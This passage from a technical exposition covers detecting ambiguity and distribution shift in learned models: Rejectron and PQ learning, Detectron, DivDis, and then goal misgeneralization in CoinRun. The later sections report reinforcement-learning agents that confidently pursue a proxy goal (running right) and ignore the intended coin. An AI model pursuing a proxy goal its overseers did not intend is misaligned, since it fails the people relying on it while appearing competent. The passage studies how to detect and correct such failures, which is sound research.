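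The right response is also different. A person can correct a mislabelled ape by choosing the other label, but a meerkat requires a change to the list of labels. A separate novelty detector is therefore still useful, even if it is worse at predicting ordinary errors. It will catch the meerkat only if its features differ from those of apes and bears, and they may not, as the dogs among the cats showed.

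The obvious solution is to add the label "anything else", so that a correct answer exists. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

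## Models trained to disagree on unlabelled data: Rejectron, Detectron and DivDis

An ensemble can miss an ambiguity if its members all happen to learn the same rule. A more direct method is to search for disagreement by training a first model as usual, then training a second to fit the same labelled data but give different answers on a batch of new, unlabelled inputs. If the second model succeeds, the labelled data do not determine the answers on those inputs. If a thorough search fails, the plausible models agree there, and the first model's answers are as trustworthy as the hypothesis class.

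Suppose the first network sorts tanks by brightness, and the new batch contains US tanks in sunshine, which the network labels "Soviet". The second network has to label every training photograph correctly and label as many of the new photographs as possible "US". It can do both by sorting the tanks by type. This exposes the ambiguity without new labels, but resolving it still requires them.

### PQ learning

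Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turned this idea into a theory. Their learner receives n labelled examples from a distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from another distribution Q, which can be anything at all. One unknown rule f, from a known class, gives the correct labels for both. The learner outputs a classifier h and a set S of inputs on which it will use h, and it abstains everywhere else. Two quantities measure how well it does:

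- the error rate on Q, which is the probability that a new input from Q lies in S and h mislabels it
- the rejection rate on P, which is the probability that a new input from P lies outside S

A PQ learner keeps the sum of the two below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every P, every Q and every f in the class.

The limit applies to rejections on P, even though the learner will be used on Q, because no general limit on Q is possible. If the new inputs look nothing like the training data, the learner may have to reject all of them. However, the rejection rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap.

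Goldwasser and colleagues use intervals to show why the learner needs to see the new inputs. Suppose the inputs are numbers, and the correct label is positive inside some interval and negative outside it. If the training data include positive examples, the label is uncertain only in the two gaps between the outermost positive examples and the nearest negative ones. Rejecting every input in those gaps guarantees no errors.

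If every training example is negative, the interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring examples. Rejecting all the gaps would reject almost all inputs, including ordinary ones from P. But a learner that can see the new inputs can reject only the gaps that contain more than k of them, and answer "negative" elsewhere. The interval lies within a single gap, so the learner makes at most k errors. In the KWIK framework, where inputs arrive one at a time, even intervals are impossible to learn.

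Seeing the whole batch also helps against an adversary. Someone who finds one input that the classifier gets wrong can submit thousands of near-copies. Each copy may look ordinary, so a rejection rule fixed in advance can accept them all, but the cluster stands out in the batch. Waiting for a batch is not always practical, but a website could label images immediately and review the day's uploads every night.

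### How Rejectron works

Rejectron is Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm for PQ learning:

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples, and start by accepting every input.
2. Search the class for a rule c that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted new inputs as possible.
3. If c disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, reject every input on which the two differ, and return to step 2.
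4. Otherwise stop, and use h on whatever remains.

Rejectron can search the version space with an ordinary training procedure, without listing the members. It builds a dataset in which each training example appears n + 1 times with its usual label, where n is the number of new inputs, and each accepted new input appears once with the opposite of h's label. A rule that gets even one training example wrong makes at least n + 1 errors, which is more than it could avoid by disagreeing with h on every new input. The rule with the fewest errors is therefore in the version space, and it disagrees with h as much as any member can.

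Errors on the accepted inputs are rare because the true rule f fits the training data and is therefore always one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the accepted new inputs, f would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

Rejectron never rejects a training example, because h and every c agree on all of them, so it rarely rejects other inputs from P. How rarely depends on the complexity of the rejection rule. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the new inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, and the final rule combines about 1/ε members of the class. Let d be the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. Ignoring logarithms, the rejection rate on P is at most about d/(nε). A smaller ε means fewer errors but more rejections, and the two balance at ε = √(d/n).

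This is the source of the Õ(√(d/n)) guarantee, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. In full, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on Q is at most 2ε\* and the rejection rate on P is at most ε\*, where

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n

For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and a million examples of each kind, that means at most 6.8% errors and 3.4% rejections.

When P and Q are the same, standard learning theory gives an error of about d/n, so halving the error takes twice as much data. Under the new bound, it takes four times as much. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this slower rate is unavoidable in general, because for every d there is a class on which no learner can bring the expected total of errors and rejections below a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs from Q.

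As with KWIK, the guarantee assumes that the true rule is in the class, and even small violations weaken it substantially. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a fraction η of the examples from both distributions, no learner can guarantee that the error rate on Q and the rejection rate on P will both stay below √(η/8), which is about 3.5% when η = 1%.

### What the labels rule out

URejectron is a version of the algorithm that uses no labels. It looks for any two rules in the class that agree on the training inputs and disagree on many of the new ones, instead of comparing other rules with h. It rejects the inputs on which the two differ, then looks for another pair. Both rules may be wrong about the training examples, as long as they make the same mistakes.

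Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the two algorithms with halfspaces, rules that label everything on one side of a straight line positive. Both algorithms reject new inputs that are very far from the training data and clearly unpredictable. They also reject a dense cluster close to some negative training examples, because a line could separate the cluster from those examples and label the whole cluster positive. Only URejectron rejects a third group.

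The one-dimensional case shows how labels matter. Each rule has a threshold and labels everything on one side of it positive. Suppose the training set has negative examples at 1 and 2 and positive examples at 4 and 5, and the new inputs form a large cluster somewhere on the line.

| Position of the cluster | Rejectron | URejectron |
|---|---|---|
| 2, on top of a training example | accepts | accepts |
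| 3, between the two classes | rejects | rejects |
| 1.5, between two negatives | accepts | rejects |
| 10, beyond the positives | accepts | rejects |

Every rule that fits the labels has a threshold between 2 and 4 and labels inputs above it positive. These rules all label 10 positive and 1.5 negative, so Rejectron can't find a disagreement at either input. URejectron can use "positive above 0" and "positive below 7", which both label all four training inputs positive but differ at 10. To get a disagreement at 1.5, it can use "positive above 1.2" and "positive above 1.8".

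The cluster at 10 is novel but unambiguous, like the 100 km taxi ride. URejectron flags it because, without labels, agreement on the training inputs doesn't determine which side is positive. URejectron is in effect a novelty detector whose distance measure comes from the hypothesis class, whereas Rejectron measures disagreement among plausible models.

Labels don't always matter this much. Any two linear fare rules that agree on the taxi company's training rides must have the same rate per kilometre, whatever that rate is, so they also agree on the 100 km ride. A label-free search would therefore accept that ride. The same property makes a Gaussian process's variance independent of the labels.

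URejectron rejects more inputs than Rejectron. Its guarantee is nearly identical because only rejections of inputs from P count toward it, and the extra rejections fall mostly on inputs that are rare under P. URejectron needs a more powerful training procedure that can search over pairs of rules, but it works with any number of classes and with any classifier.

### Upper-case letters and repeated mistakes

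Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on handwriting. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters, then made two test sets of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was lower-case letters. In the natural set, the other half was upper-case versions of the same letters. In the adversarial set, the other half came from a simulated spammer, who found one misclassified image of each letter and submitted 3,000 copies of it, each with a single pixel changed imperceptibly.

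The experiments used the simplest form of URejectron, with one round. It trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images, and rejects those that the classifier clearly identifies as test images. In both tests, with a suitable threshold, it rejected few ordinary letters and made few errors on the images it accepted.

For comparison, they ran SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain but is trained without the test inputs. It did very well on the natural set, where its error rate was 0.81% and almost everything it rejected was an upper-case letter. On the adversarial set its error rate was 76.78%, because it accepted the spammer's copies.

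The adversarial result supports the claim that a batch contains information missing from single inputs, although near-copies of eight images are an easy cluster to find. The experiment provides much less evidence about disagreement, because a classifier that separates training images from test images measures novelty. It would reject upper-case letters even if h labelled them all correctly. Testing the advantage of using labels would have required running Rejectron itself.

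### Rejecting inputs or rejecting the whole batch

Rejectron relies on always finding the best rule in the class, which is computationally intractable even for some very simple classes. Later theorists have looked for algorithms that are efficient from start to finish. Many study a coarser problem, testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning). A TDS learner either rejects the entire test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier with error at most ε on Q. It must accept with high probability when Q is the same as P.

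*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that any efficient TDS learner can be turned into an efficient PQ learner when nothing is assumed about P or Q. In this setting, making one decision about a batch is therefore no easier than making a separate decision about every input.

If the TDS learner accepts, its classifier already meets the PQ requirements without rejecting any inputs. If it rejects, it has distinguished P from Q using m inputs. When a sample from P is replaced with a sample from Q one input at a time, the learner's probability of rejecting must rise by at least about 1/m at some step, so the learner can serve as a weak test of whether a single input came from P or Q. The conversion combines many such tests to divide the input space into three kinds of region. In regions where the TDS learner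 accepts, the PQ learner uses the TDS learner's classifier for that region. It abstains in regions where nearly all inputs come from Q. The remaining regions contain so little of Q that any label is acceptable.

PQ learning of halfspaces was already known to be at least as hard as learning rules of the form "any of these combinations of conditions holds", for which finding an efficient algorithm is a long-standing open problem. The equivalence implies the same for TDS learning of halfspaces, even when all the inputs are well away from the boundary.

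There are two ways around this, and one is to let the learner request labels. Klivans and colleagues give an efficient PQ learner for halfspaces that may request labels for inputs of its own choosing before it sees the test set. Suppose the true label is the sign of w·x, where w and x have length 1. The learner uses the labels it requests to find an estimate ŵ within γ/3 of w. The values ŵ·x and w·x then differ by at most γ/3, so they have the same sign whenever |ŵ·x| is at least 2γ/3. The learner answers in those cases, since every weight vector that could still be the true one gives the same label. It then transforms the data to move a fair share of the remaining inputs away from the boundary, and repeats the process.

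The other way is to assume something about the training distribution but allow any test distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the first efficient TDS algorithms for broad classes of regression problems, including networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, when the training inputs are bounded and satisfy a condition on their tails. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) uses a similar tail condition for PQ learning and for a tolerant kind of TDS learning. These results are still far from covering the networks that people deploy. The problem is even harder without the assumption that some rule in the class is perfect. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a new standard for that case and shows that meeting it is at least as hard as ordinary learning with imperfect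 rules.

### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced Detectron, a practical relative of Rejectron, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. Like a TDS learner, Detectron tests a batch as a whole, but it works with neural networks and decision trees and needs as few as ten new inputs. It lacks Rejectron's guarantee on errors.

Detectron's main component is the constrained disagreement classifier. Given a deployed model f, this is a second model of the same type, trained with the same algorithm, that performs about as well as f on fresh data from P but disagrees with f as much as possible on the new batch. With two classes, training a model to disagree means flipping f's labels. With N classes, Detectron uses a loss that averages −log p over the N − 1 classes that f did not choose, where p is the probability the new model gives each class. Minimising this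 loss lowers the probability of f's answer and spreads the rest evenly over the other classes.

Rejectron makes the training data count more by copying each example n + 1 times, which is impractical for a large dataset. Detectron instead gives each new input a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of new inputs in the batch. With 20 new inputs, disagreeing on all of them counts for 20/21, slightly less than getting one more training example right.

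The test goes as follows:

1. Train a constrained disagreement classifier on the new batch, and set aside the inputs on which it disagrees with f.
2. Train another on the inputs that remain, and continue in this way for up to five classifiers.
3. Record the fraction of the batch on which any of them disagreed with f.
4. Repeat the whole process 100 times on batches of the same size drawn from held-out familiar data.
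5. Raise an alarm if the fraction for the new batch exceeds 95% of the fractions for the familiar ones.

The comparison in the last two steps makes the method usable with neural networks. A large network can learn to disagree with f about almost anything, including ordinary inputs, so disagreement alone is weak evidence that a batch is unfamiliar. Detectron therefore tests whether disagreeing is easier on the new batch than on familiar data. A variant averages the predictions of f and the disagreement classifiers, and tests whether the entropy of the average is distributed differently on the new batch than on familiar data.

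Ginsberg and colleagues tested it on three shifts that reduce a model's performance. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 87% on CIFAR-10 to 77% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of photographs collected to resemble the original. In Camelyon, accuracy fell from 93% to 81% on tissue images from a different hospital. For the third shift, they applied a heart disease model trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary to patients in Switzerland and Long Beach. The table gives the percentage of shifted batches that each test detected at a 5% false alarm rate.

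| Test | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Camelyon, 10 images | Camelyon, 50 images | Heart, 10 patients | Heart, 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis | 5 | 4 | 16 | 89 | 11 | 66 |
| Classifier of old against new inputs | 3 | 4 | 11 | 59 | 15 | 98 |
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 23 | 74 | 10 | 13 | 2 | 32 |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 33 | 68 | 14 | 82 | 13 | 64 |
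| Detectron, disagreement | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 | 24 | 82 |
| Detectron, entropy | 35 | 92 | 97 | 100 | 45 | 100 |

On CIFAR-10.1, the two tests based on novelty did no better than chance. Its photographs look much like CIFAR-10's, but models that fit CIFAR-10 disagree about them. On Camelyon, ordinary ensemble disagreement detected only 13% of batches of 50, while Detectron detected 96%. The ensemble's members mostly agreed about the new hospital's images, although it was easy to find networks that fit the training data and disagreed about those images. This is some of the best evidence that searching for disagreement works better than relying on whatever disagreement an ordinary ensemble happens to show.

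The heart disease columns are a less even comparison, because Detectron and the classifier that tells old inputs from new ones used decision trees, while the other tests used a neural network. All three shifts in the table are harmful, so it shows how often Detectron detects a harmful shift but not how often it flags a harmless one.

Detectron defines a shift as harmful if some set of models that all do well on P disagree with one another more often on Q, so in principle it should ignore harmless shifts. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, and found that it was about equally accurate at every tested angle from −5 to 85 degrees. If all well-trained networks handle those angles, they will agree on a batch of digits at 50 degrees, even though that angle is new to them.

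What counts as harmful therefore depends on the type of model. In a two-dimensional example where the true boundary is a quadratic curve, Ginsberg and colleagues compare a batch near the training data with one farther away. Straight-line boundaries that fit the data can't disagree about either batch, so Detectron would miss both. Quadratic boundaries disagree only about the distant batch, while boundaries of degree three or more disagree about both. As the class of models becomes more flexible, disagreement resembles novelty more closely, as it did when Lipschitz functions replaced linear fares.

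Training time has a similar effect. With 100 new images, the gap in disagreement between shifted and familiar batches was largest after about 50 training steps. After much longer training, the classifiers disagreed with f on every image in both batches, so the gap closed. To prevent this, Detectron stops training early if accuracy on familiar data falls by more than 5%.

### DivDis

A system that finds two plausible rules can abstain wherever they differ, or it can try to identify which one is right. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) takes the second approach with a method called DivDis. It trains one network with shared features and several output layers, or heads. Each head learns to predict the training labels and to disagree with the other heads on unlabelled inputs from the setting where the system will be used.

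Lee, Yao and Finn decided against rewarding disagreement directly. The head that disagrees most with a brightness head on new photographs is its exact opposite there, which calls every dark picture Soviet. But that head still depends only on brightness. DivDis instead minimizes the mutual information between each pair of heads on the new inputs, which is how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

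I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

The sum is over all pairs of answers a and b. If the new photographs contain all four combinations of tank and weather equally often, a head that classifies by brightness has 1 bit of mutual information with a copy of itself or with a head that always gives the opposite answer. It has 0 bits with a head that classifies by tank type, because brightness doesn't predict tank type in these photographs.

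A head that gave every new input the same label would also have no mutual information with the others, so another term in the loss keeps each head's label proportions close to what the designer expects.

To choose a head, DivDis has a person label the new inputs on which the heads differ most, and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. It usually uses two heads and 16 labels, though a single label was sometimes enough. This resembles the enumeration algorithm abstaining on a sunny US tank, except that DivDis has only a few rules to choose from and selects the inputs to label from a whole batch.

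Lee, Yao and Finn tested DivDis on datasets where a misleading cue predicts the training labels perfectly. In one, every waterbird in the training set appears on a water background and every landbird on a land background. The unlabelled photographs also include waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and background.

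| Method, with two models or heads | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, better member chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The labels for choosing a model barely helped the ordinary ensemble, presumably because both of its members relied on the background. On this dataset and a similar one of celebrity faces, DivDis did better with 4 labels from the new setting than two other methods did with 128.

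Another experiment puts two pictures in each input, a handwritten digit and a photograph. In training, a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck, and the photograph is meant to determine the label. When the pairing no longer held, three other methods, including ordinary training, did no better than guessing. DivDis was over 75% accurate, and maps of which parts of the input each head relied on showed that one head had learned to use the digit and the other the photograph. A person can use these maps to choose a head without any new labels.

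DivDis also did well where nobody had planted a misleading cue. On Camelyon, it was 90.4% accurate on images from a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images. Its results were weaker on the original celebrity dataset, where the cue is not perfect. Its worst-group accuracy there was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a method whose settings were tuned using group labels.

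D-BAT, a method from the same period, trains separate models one after another and rewards each new model for disagreeing with the earlier ones on the unlabelled inputs.

### When forced disagreement fails

None of these methods can distinguish between two rules that agree on every new input. If the new photographs show only sunny Soviet tanks and cloudy US ones, the tank-type and brightness rules agree on all of them. That does no harm while new photographs follow the same pattern, but the methods can't use these photographs to detect that the rules would disagree on a sunny US tank.

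The proportion of cases in the batch that separate the rules also matters. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) measures this with the spurious ratio, the share of unlabelled inputs on which the misleading rule and the true rule agree. At a ratio of 0, every new photograph is a sunny US tank or a cloudy Soviet one, so the tank-type rule contradicts the brightness rule every time, and D-BAT rewards this contradiction. At a ratio of 0.5, the two rules are independent, and DivDis rewards this independence.

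Benoit and colleagues confirmed this on the paired digits and photographs. D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy was up to 30 points lower at other ratios. When Lee, Yao and Finn tested DivDis on these pairs, their unlabelled set had no correlation between digit and photograph, which is ideal for DivDis. In a real application, nobody knows the ratio without knowing the true rule.

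The other difficulty is that flexible networks can disagree in many ways that have nothing to do with the task. If a network can fit any labels, the training data don't restrict its answers on new inputs, so m new inputs and q classes allow qᵐ different sets of answers. Benoit and colleagues proved that a two-class problem can have 2m − 1 models, each pair agreeing on at most half of the m inputs, with none of the models right more than half the time.

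The smallest interesting case has two new photographs, both of US tanks. One model labels them "US, Soviet", another "Soviet, US" and a third "Soviet, Soviet". Any two of these models agree on at most one photograph, so they are as diverse as the method could require. But none labels both photographs correctly, so choosing among them cannot give the right rule.

Forced disagreement works in practice because a network trained to disagree still tends to label data using rules that are easy for it to learn, and in the successful experiments the true rule was one of these. The results therefore depend heavily on the network. On two image datasets, replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and adding more heads or models did not make up the difference.

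Which network works better also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into two groups of five classes and arranged the training set so that two misleading rules also fitted it, one easy for a simple fully connected network to learn and one easy for a ResNet-18. They then ran D-BAT with the same labelled data and two different unlabelled sets. With the first set, the fully connected network scored 89.2% and the ResNet 56.7%; with the second, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%.

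Sometimes no unlabelled inputs from the new setting are available. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks*, tried to make them with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Their training images showed simple objects whose colour, orientation, size and shape each predicted the label perfectly. A generator trained on these images produced combinations that had never appeared in training, such as a green square. The researchers then trained 100 networks to disagree about the generated images.

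When the networks were not trained to disagree, all 100 relied on colour. With an objective adapted from DivDis, 94 still did, and none relied mainly on shape or orientation. A stronger objective reduced the number relying on colour to 75, but the networks' average accuracy on ordinary images fell from 100% to 62%. Real images with mixed features gave similar results, so the generator was not the main problem. Networks that get more than a third of ordinary images wrong are no longer plausible models, and their disagreement shows little about what the training labels leave undetermined.

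## CoinRun: an agent that does not notice the moved coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. The agent scores only by reaching the coin, which is worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. All 100,000 computer-generated training levels had the coin at the right end, next to a wall. The trained agents reached the coin reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end, but they generally ignored the coin.

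This is goal misgeneralization. To distinguish it from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through a level:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R)·η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d)·η(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R, and the second over fixed rules d that choose an action for each observation without any goal. The weights η are the prior probabilities of the goals and rules. If reward is low and the first quantity is larger, the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. In a test on a small grid, this method gave a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed to paths that led to where the goal used to be, and 7% to paths that mostly wandered at random. The sums are intractable for a game like CoinRun, so there the diagnosis depends on watching the agent.

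*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem more broadly, to include systems trained without rewards. It attributes the problem to two settings of a network's weights that both do well in training but behave differently afterwards. These settings are plausible models that disagree, and training has picked the wrong one.

### Where the two goals part

"Get the coin" and "go right" both fit the training levels because the coin was always at the right end. The reward was correct, but more levels of the same kind would not have helped distinguish the two goals.

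Even with the coin moved, the goals of getting the coin and heading right often lead to the same result, because an agent heading right collects any coin on its route by accident. The results differ when the coin is on a ledge that the agent can jump over or pass beneath. Both goals usually require moving right until the agent gets there, but once it has passed the coin, it must turn back if its goal is to get the coin. Two policies (rules for choosing actions) with these goals might therefore agree until the agent reaches the coin, while two estimates of the reward for reaching the coin could differ as soon as it came into view.

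In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often an agent collects a moved coin by accident. An agent trained the same way as Langosco's collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins. A script that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right collected it in 55.50%. The script didn't avoid monsters, which could explain the difference.

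A better comparison is between visible and invisible coins. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than a policy that treats it as invisible would. Shah and colleagues, using a different training algorithm and averaging over ten runs, found nearly identical rewards with visible and invisible coins. Any effect of the coin on the agent's behavior is small.

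Slightly varying the coin's position in training largely solves the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent pursued coins anywhere in the level, including parts where it had never seen one. A novelty detector could still flag a coin near the start of a level, but this would be a false alarm because the agent now handles such coins correctly.

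### The actor and the critic

The CoinRun agents have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco et al. compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher for images from the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the agent passed through the wall, but the actor kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. So the actor had learned to move right, and the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

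The two parts of the agent therefore disagree about the goal, but comparing them would not give a useful warning when the agent runs past the coin. Their disagreement is about what to do at the wall, and neither part responds much to the coin.

### Asking an expert for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help. They trained a "weak" agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and an "expert" on levels with moved coins. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. At each step it could act alone or ask the expert to choose the action.

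The first five methods decided when to ask using the weak agent's own action probabilities. The agent asked if any one of these scores suggested too much uncertainty:

- the probability of its most likely action
- the logit of its most likely action
- the probability of the action it had actually sampled
- the logit of that sampled action
- the entropy of all its action probabilities

Each method used one score, with a threshold taken from the training levels. For example, the agent might ask the expert for help whenever its highest action probability was below the 20th percentile of its training values. Trinh and colleagues compared methods at equal rates of asking because the cost of an expert's time varies widely between applications.

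All five methods did better than never asking, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from one another. But with the threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent asked on about 20% of steps when the coin was moved, and the rate roughly matched the percentile at other thresholds too. We would expect the same rates on the training levels, so by these measures the agent was hardly more uncertain overall when the coin was moved.

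The agent also asked for help at the wrong times. It rarely asked when it reached the coin, since an agent that has learned to run right has no reason to be uncertain about its next action just because a coin is nearby. It asked most often after reaching the right wall, when it had already made its mistake. In training, the level ended there when the agent took the coin, so it had no practice at choosing actions beside a wall with no coin.

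### Deep-SVDD

Trinh and colleagues next tried a novelty detector called Deep-SVDD, short for deep support vector data description. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, designed it to learn what ordinary data look like without any labels. It trains a network φ to send all the training inputs close to a fixed point c, by minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ |φ(xᵢ) − c|² + a penalty on large weights

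The novelty score of a new input x is |φ(x) − c|², the squared distance from φ(x) to c. Ideally, the network can place ordinary inputs near c only by learning what they have in common, so unusual inputs land farther away.

The network could also reach an average distance of zero by mapping every input to c, which would make the detector useless. Ruff and colleagues showed that this is possible if the network's layers have bias terms, which are constants added to their outputs, because a layer whose weights are all zero would then produce the same output for every input. They therefore remove the bias terms and fix c in advance, usually at the average output of the untrained network.

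These precautions rule out complete collapse, but the network can still lose information, as with feature collapse in a classifier. If one input is always zero in training, the penalty on large weights weakens the network's response to it, so a later change in that input may barely affect the score.

Trinh and colleagues trained one Deep-SVDD detector on the raw game images and another on features from the weak agent's next-to-last layer. The raw-image detector did only slightly better than the action scores, while the feature detector did clearly better.

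A likely reason the raw-image detector performed poorly is that the coin takes up very few pixels, while backgrounds, ground colours and monsters vary a great deal. A simpler detector shows how this variation can hide a real change. Suppose the novelty score is the sum of the squares of 1,000 independent variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in ordinary images. The score averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Suppose also that moving the coin adds 25 to the score, as much as a variable five standard deviations from its mean. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images will then flag only about 13% of images with a moved coin. A detector that measured only the coin's position would easily catch the change, because the other variables would not add noise to its score.

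### Asking at random

Asking for help at random worked about as well as the two Deep-SVDD detectors and, at the same rate of asking, significantly better than all five action scores. The detector that used the agent's features asked throughout the level, as the random method did, and Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of a coin in the middle. The detector's advantage over the action scores is therefore not evidence that it detected the coin.

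Trinh and colleagues suspect that asking at random works because it brings in the expert early. If an agent spends 20 steps near the coin and asks on a random 10% of steps, it has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance of getting at least one expert action there. An agent that asks just as often but only at the right wall gets no expert actions near the coin. One action may not be enough to collect the coin, but it can change which ledge the agent lands on.

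So a useless warning signal can look valuable when compared with never asking the expert for help. The expert's actions are helpful in themselves, and even a signal unrelated to the problem will trigger some requests at the right time.

### Two helpers trained on the test levels

To find out how much better an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers that chose at each step between the weak agent's action and the expert's. They trained both on levels with moved coins, which would be impossible in most real applications. One helper received the raw image, and the other only the weak agent's features. The table gives the percentage of steps on which each chose the expert's action.

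| Helper's input | Coin present | Coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Weak agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The raw-image helper learned to ask for help when a coin appeared in the middle of the level, so the image contains enough information to detect the moved coin. The Deep-SVDD detector received no rewards from the test levels, so it could not learn from them that the coin's position, a small detail in the image, mattered more than the background.

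The other helper asked less than half as often when the coin was present. It tended to ask near ledges, where the weak agent needed to know whether to jump and how far. Many coins in the test levels were on ledges, so asking there was a good strategy for an agent that couldn't see coins.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's features probably don't represent the coin. If so, a novelty detector that uses only these features can't flag a moved coin, whatever its threshold. The evidence is indirect, though. The features might contain some information about the coin that the helper didn't learn to use, and the difference between 6.1% and 13.4% could come from ledges or other things that vary with the coin. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to predict from the features whether a coin is in view.

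Both helpers did far better than all the other methods and even outperformed the expert playing alone. Since one of them apparently ignored the coin, a high score in this game doesn't prove that a system has detected the ambiguity about its goal.

Other agents do represent the object they should be seeking. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in a maze, where the cheese was in or near the top right corner during training. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of these networks and found circuits that track its goal. The network pursued several goals depending on the context, and changing its internal representations redirected it predictably. So training with rewards can produce features that omit an important object, but it does not always do so.

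### A wider test of when to ask

The same group later built YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) uses this benchmark to compare 23 methods in 19 environments, including games and robot tasks. The benchmark deducts points for each step of help. If the expert averages 10 points over 50 steps, or 0.2 per step, a penalty setting of 0.5 deducts 0.1 points for each step of help, so leaving the whole task to the expert scores about 5 points. Each method's final score combines its results at several penalty settings.

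The benchmark can also choose thresholds without access to the expert or the test levels. It simulates the test on the training levels, with an undertrained copy of the agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. This generally worked well, but CoinRun was one of two notable exceptions where choosing the threshold under real test conditions would have helped considerably.

No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a well-chosen probability, again performed surprisingly well. Scores based on the agent's actions significantly outperformed Deep-SVDD in 10 environments. For helpers trained on the test tasks, adding the raw observations improved performance in 15 environments, which supports the earlier finding that an agent's own features can leave out useful information.

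The benchmark doesn't show what would work for a moved coin, because its CoinRun agents are trained on easy levels and tested on hard ones. An agent with the right goal can fail on a hard level because it lacks skill, and its uncertainty about which action to take may be a good reason to ask for help. When the coin is moved, the agent has the skill but confidently pursues the wrong goal.

### Would disagreement have worked?

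Trinh and colleagues tested action scores from a single policy and Deep-SVDD, which measures novelty, but they did not measure disagreement between candidate goals. Their study therefore shows that several other signals failed, but not whether disagreement would have worked.

An ordinary ensemble of CoinRun agents would probably have failed too. Langosco and colleagues report that agents trained from different random seeds consistently behaved the same way. If all the members have learned to go right, they will agree as they run past the coin, like an ensemble of only brightness networks. Adding new output layers to the weak agent's features would not help either if those features omit the coin, because none of the new layers could learn to seek it.

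Recent work has begun to map which goals agents learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, either with one goal or with two goals in succession. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They tried to summarise each agent's choices by giving every object a score s, so that the agent prefers A to B with probability

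1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

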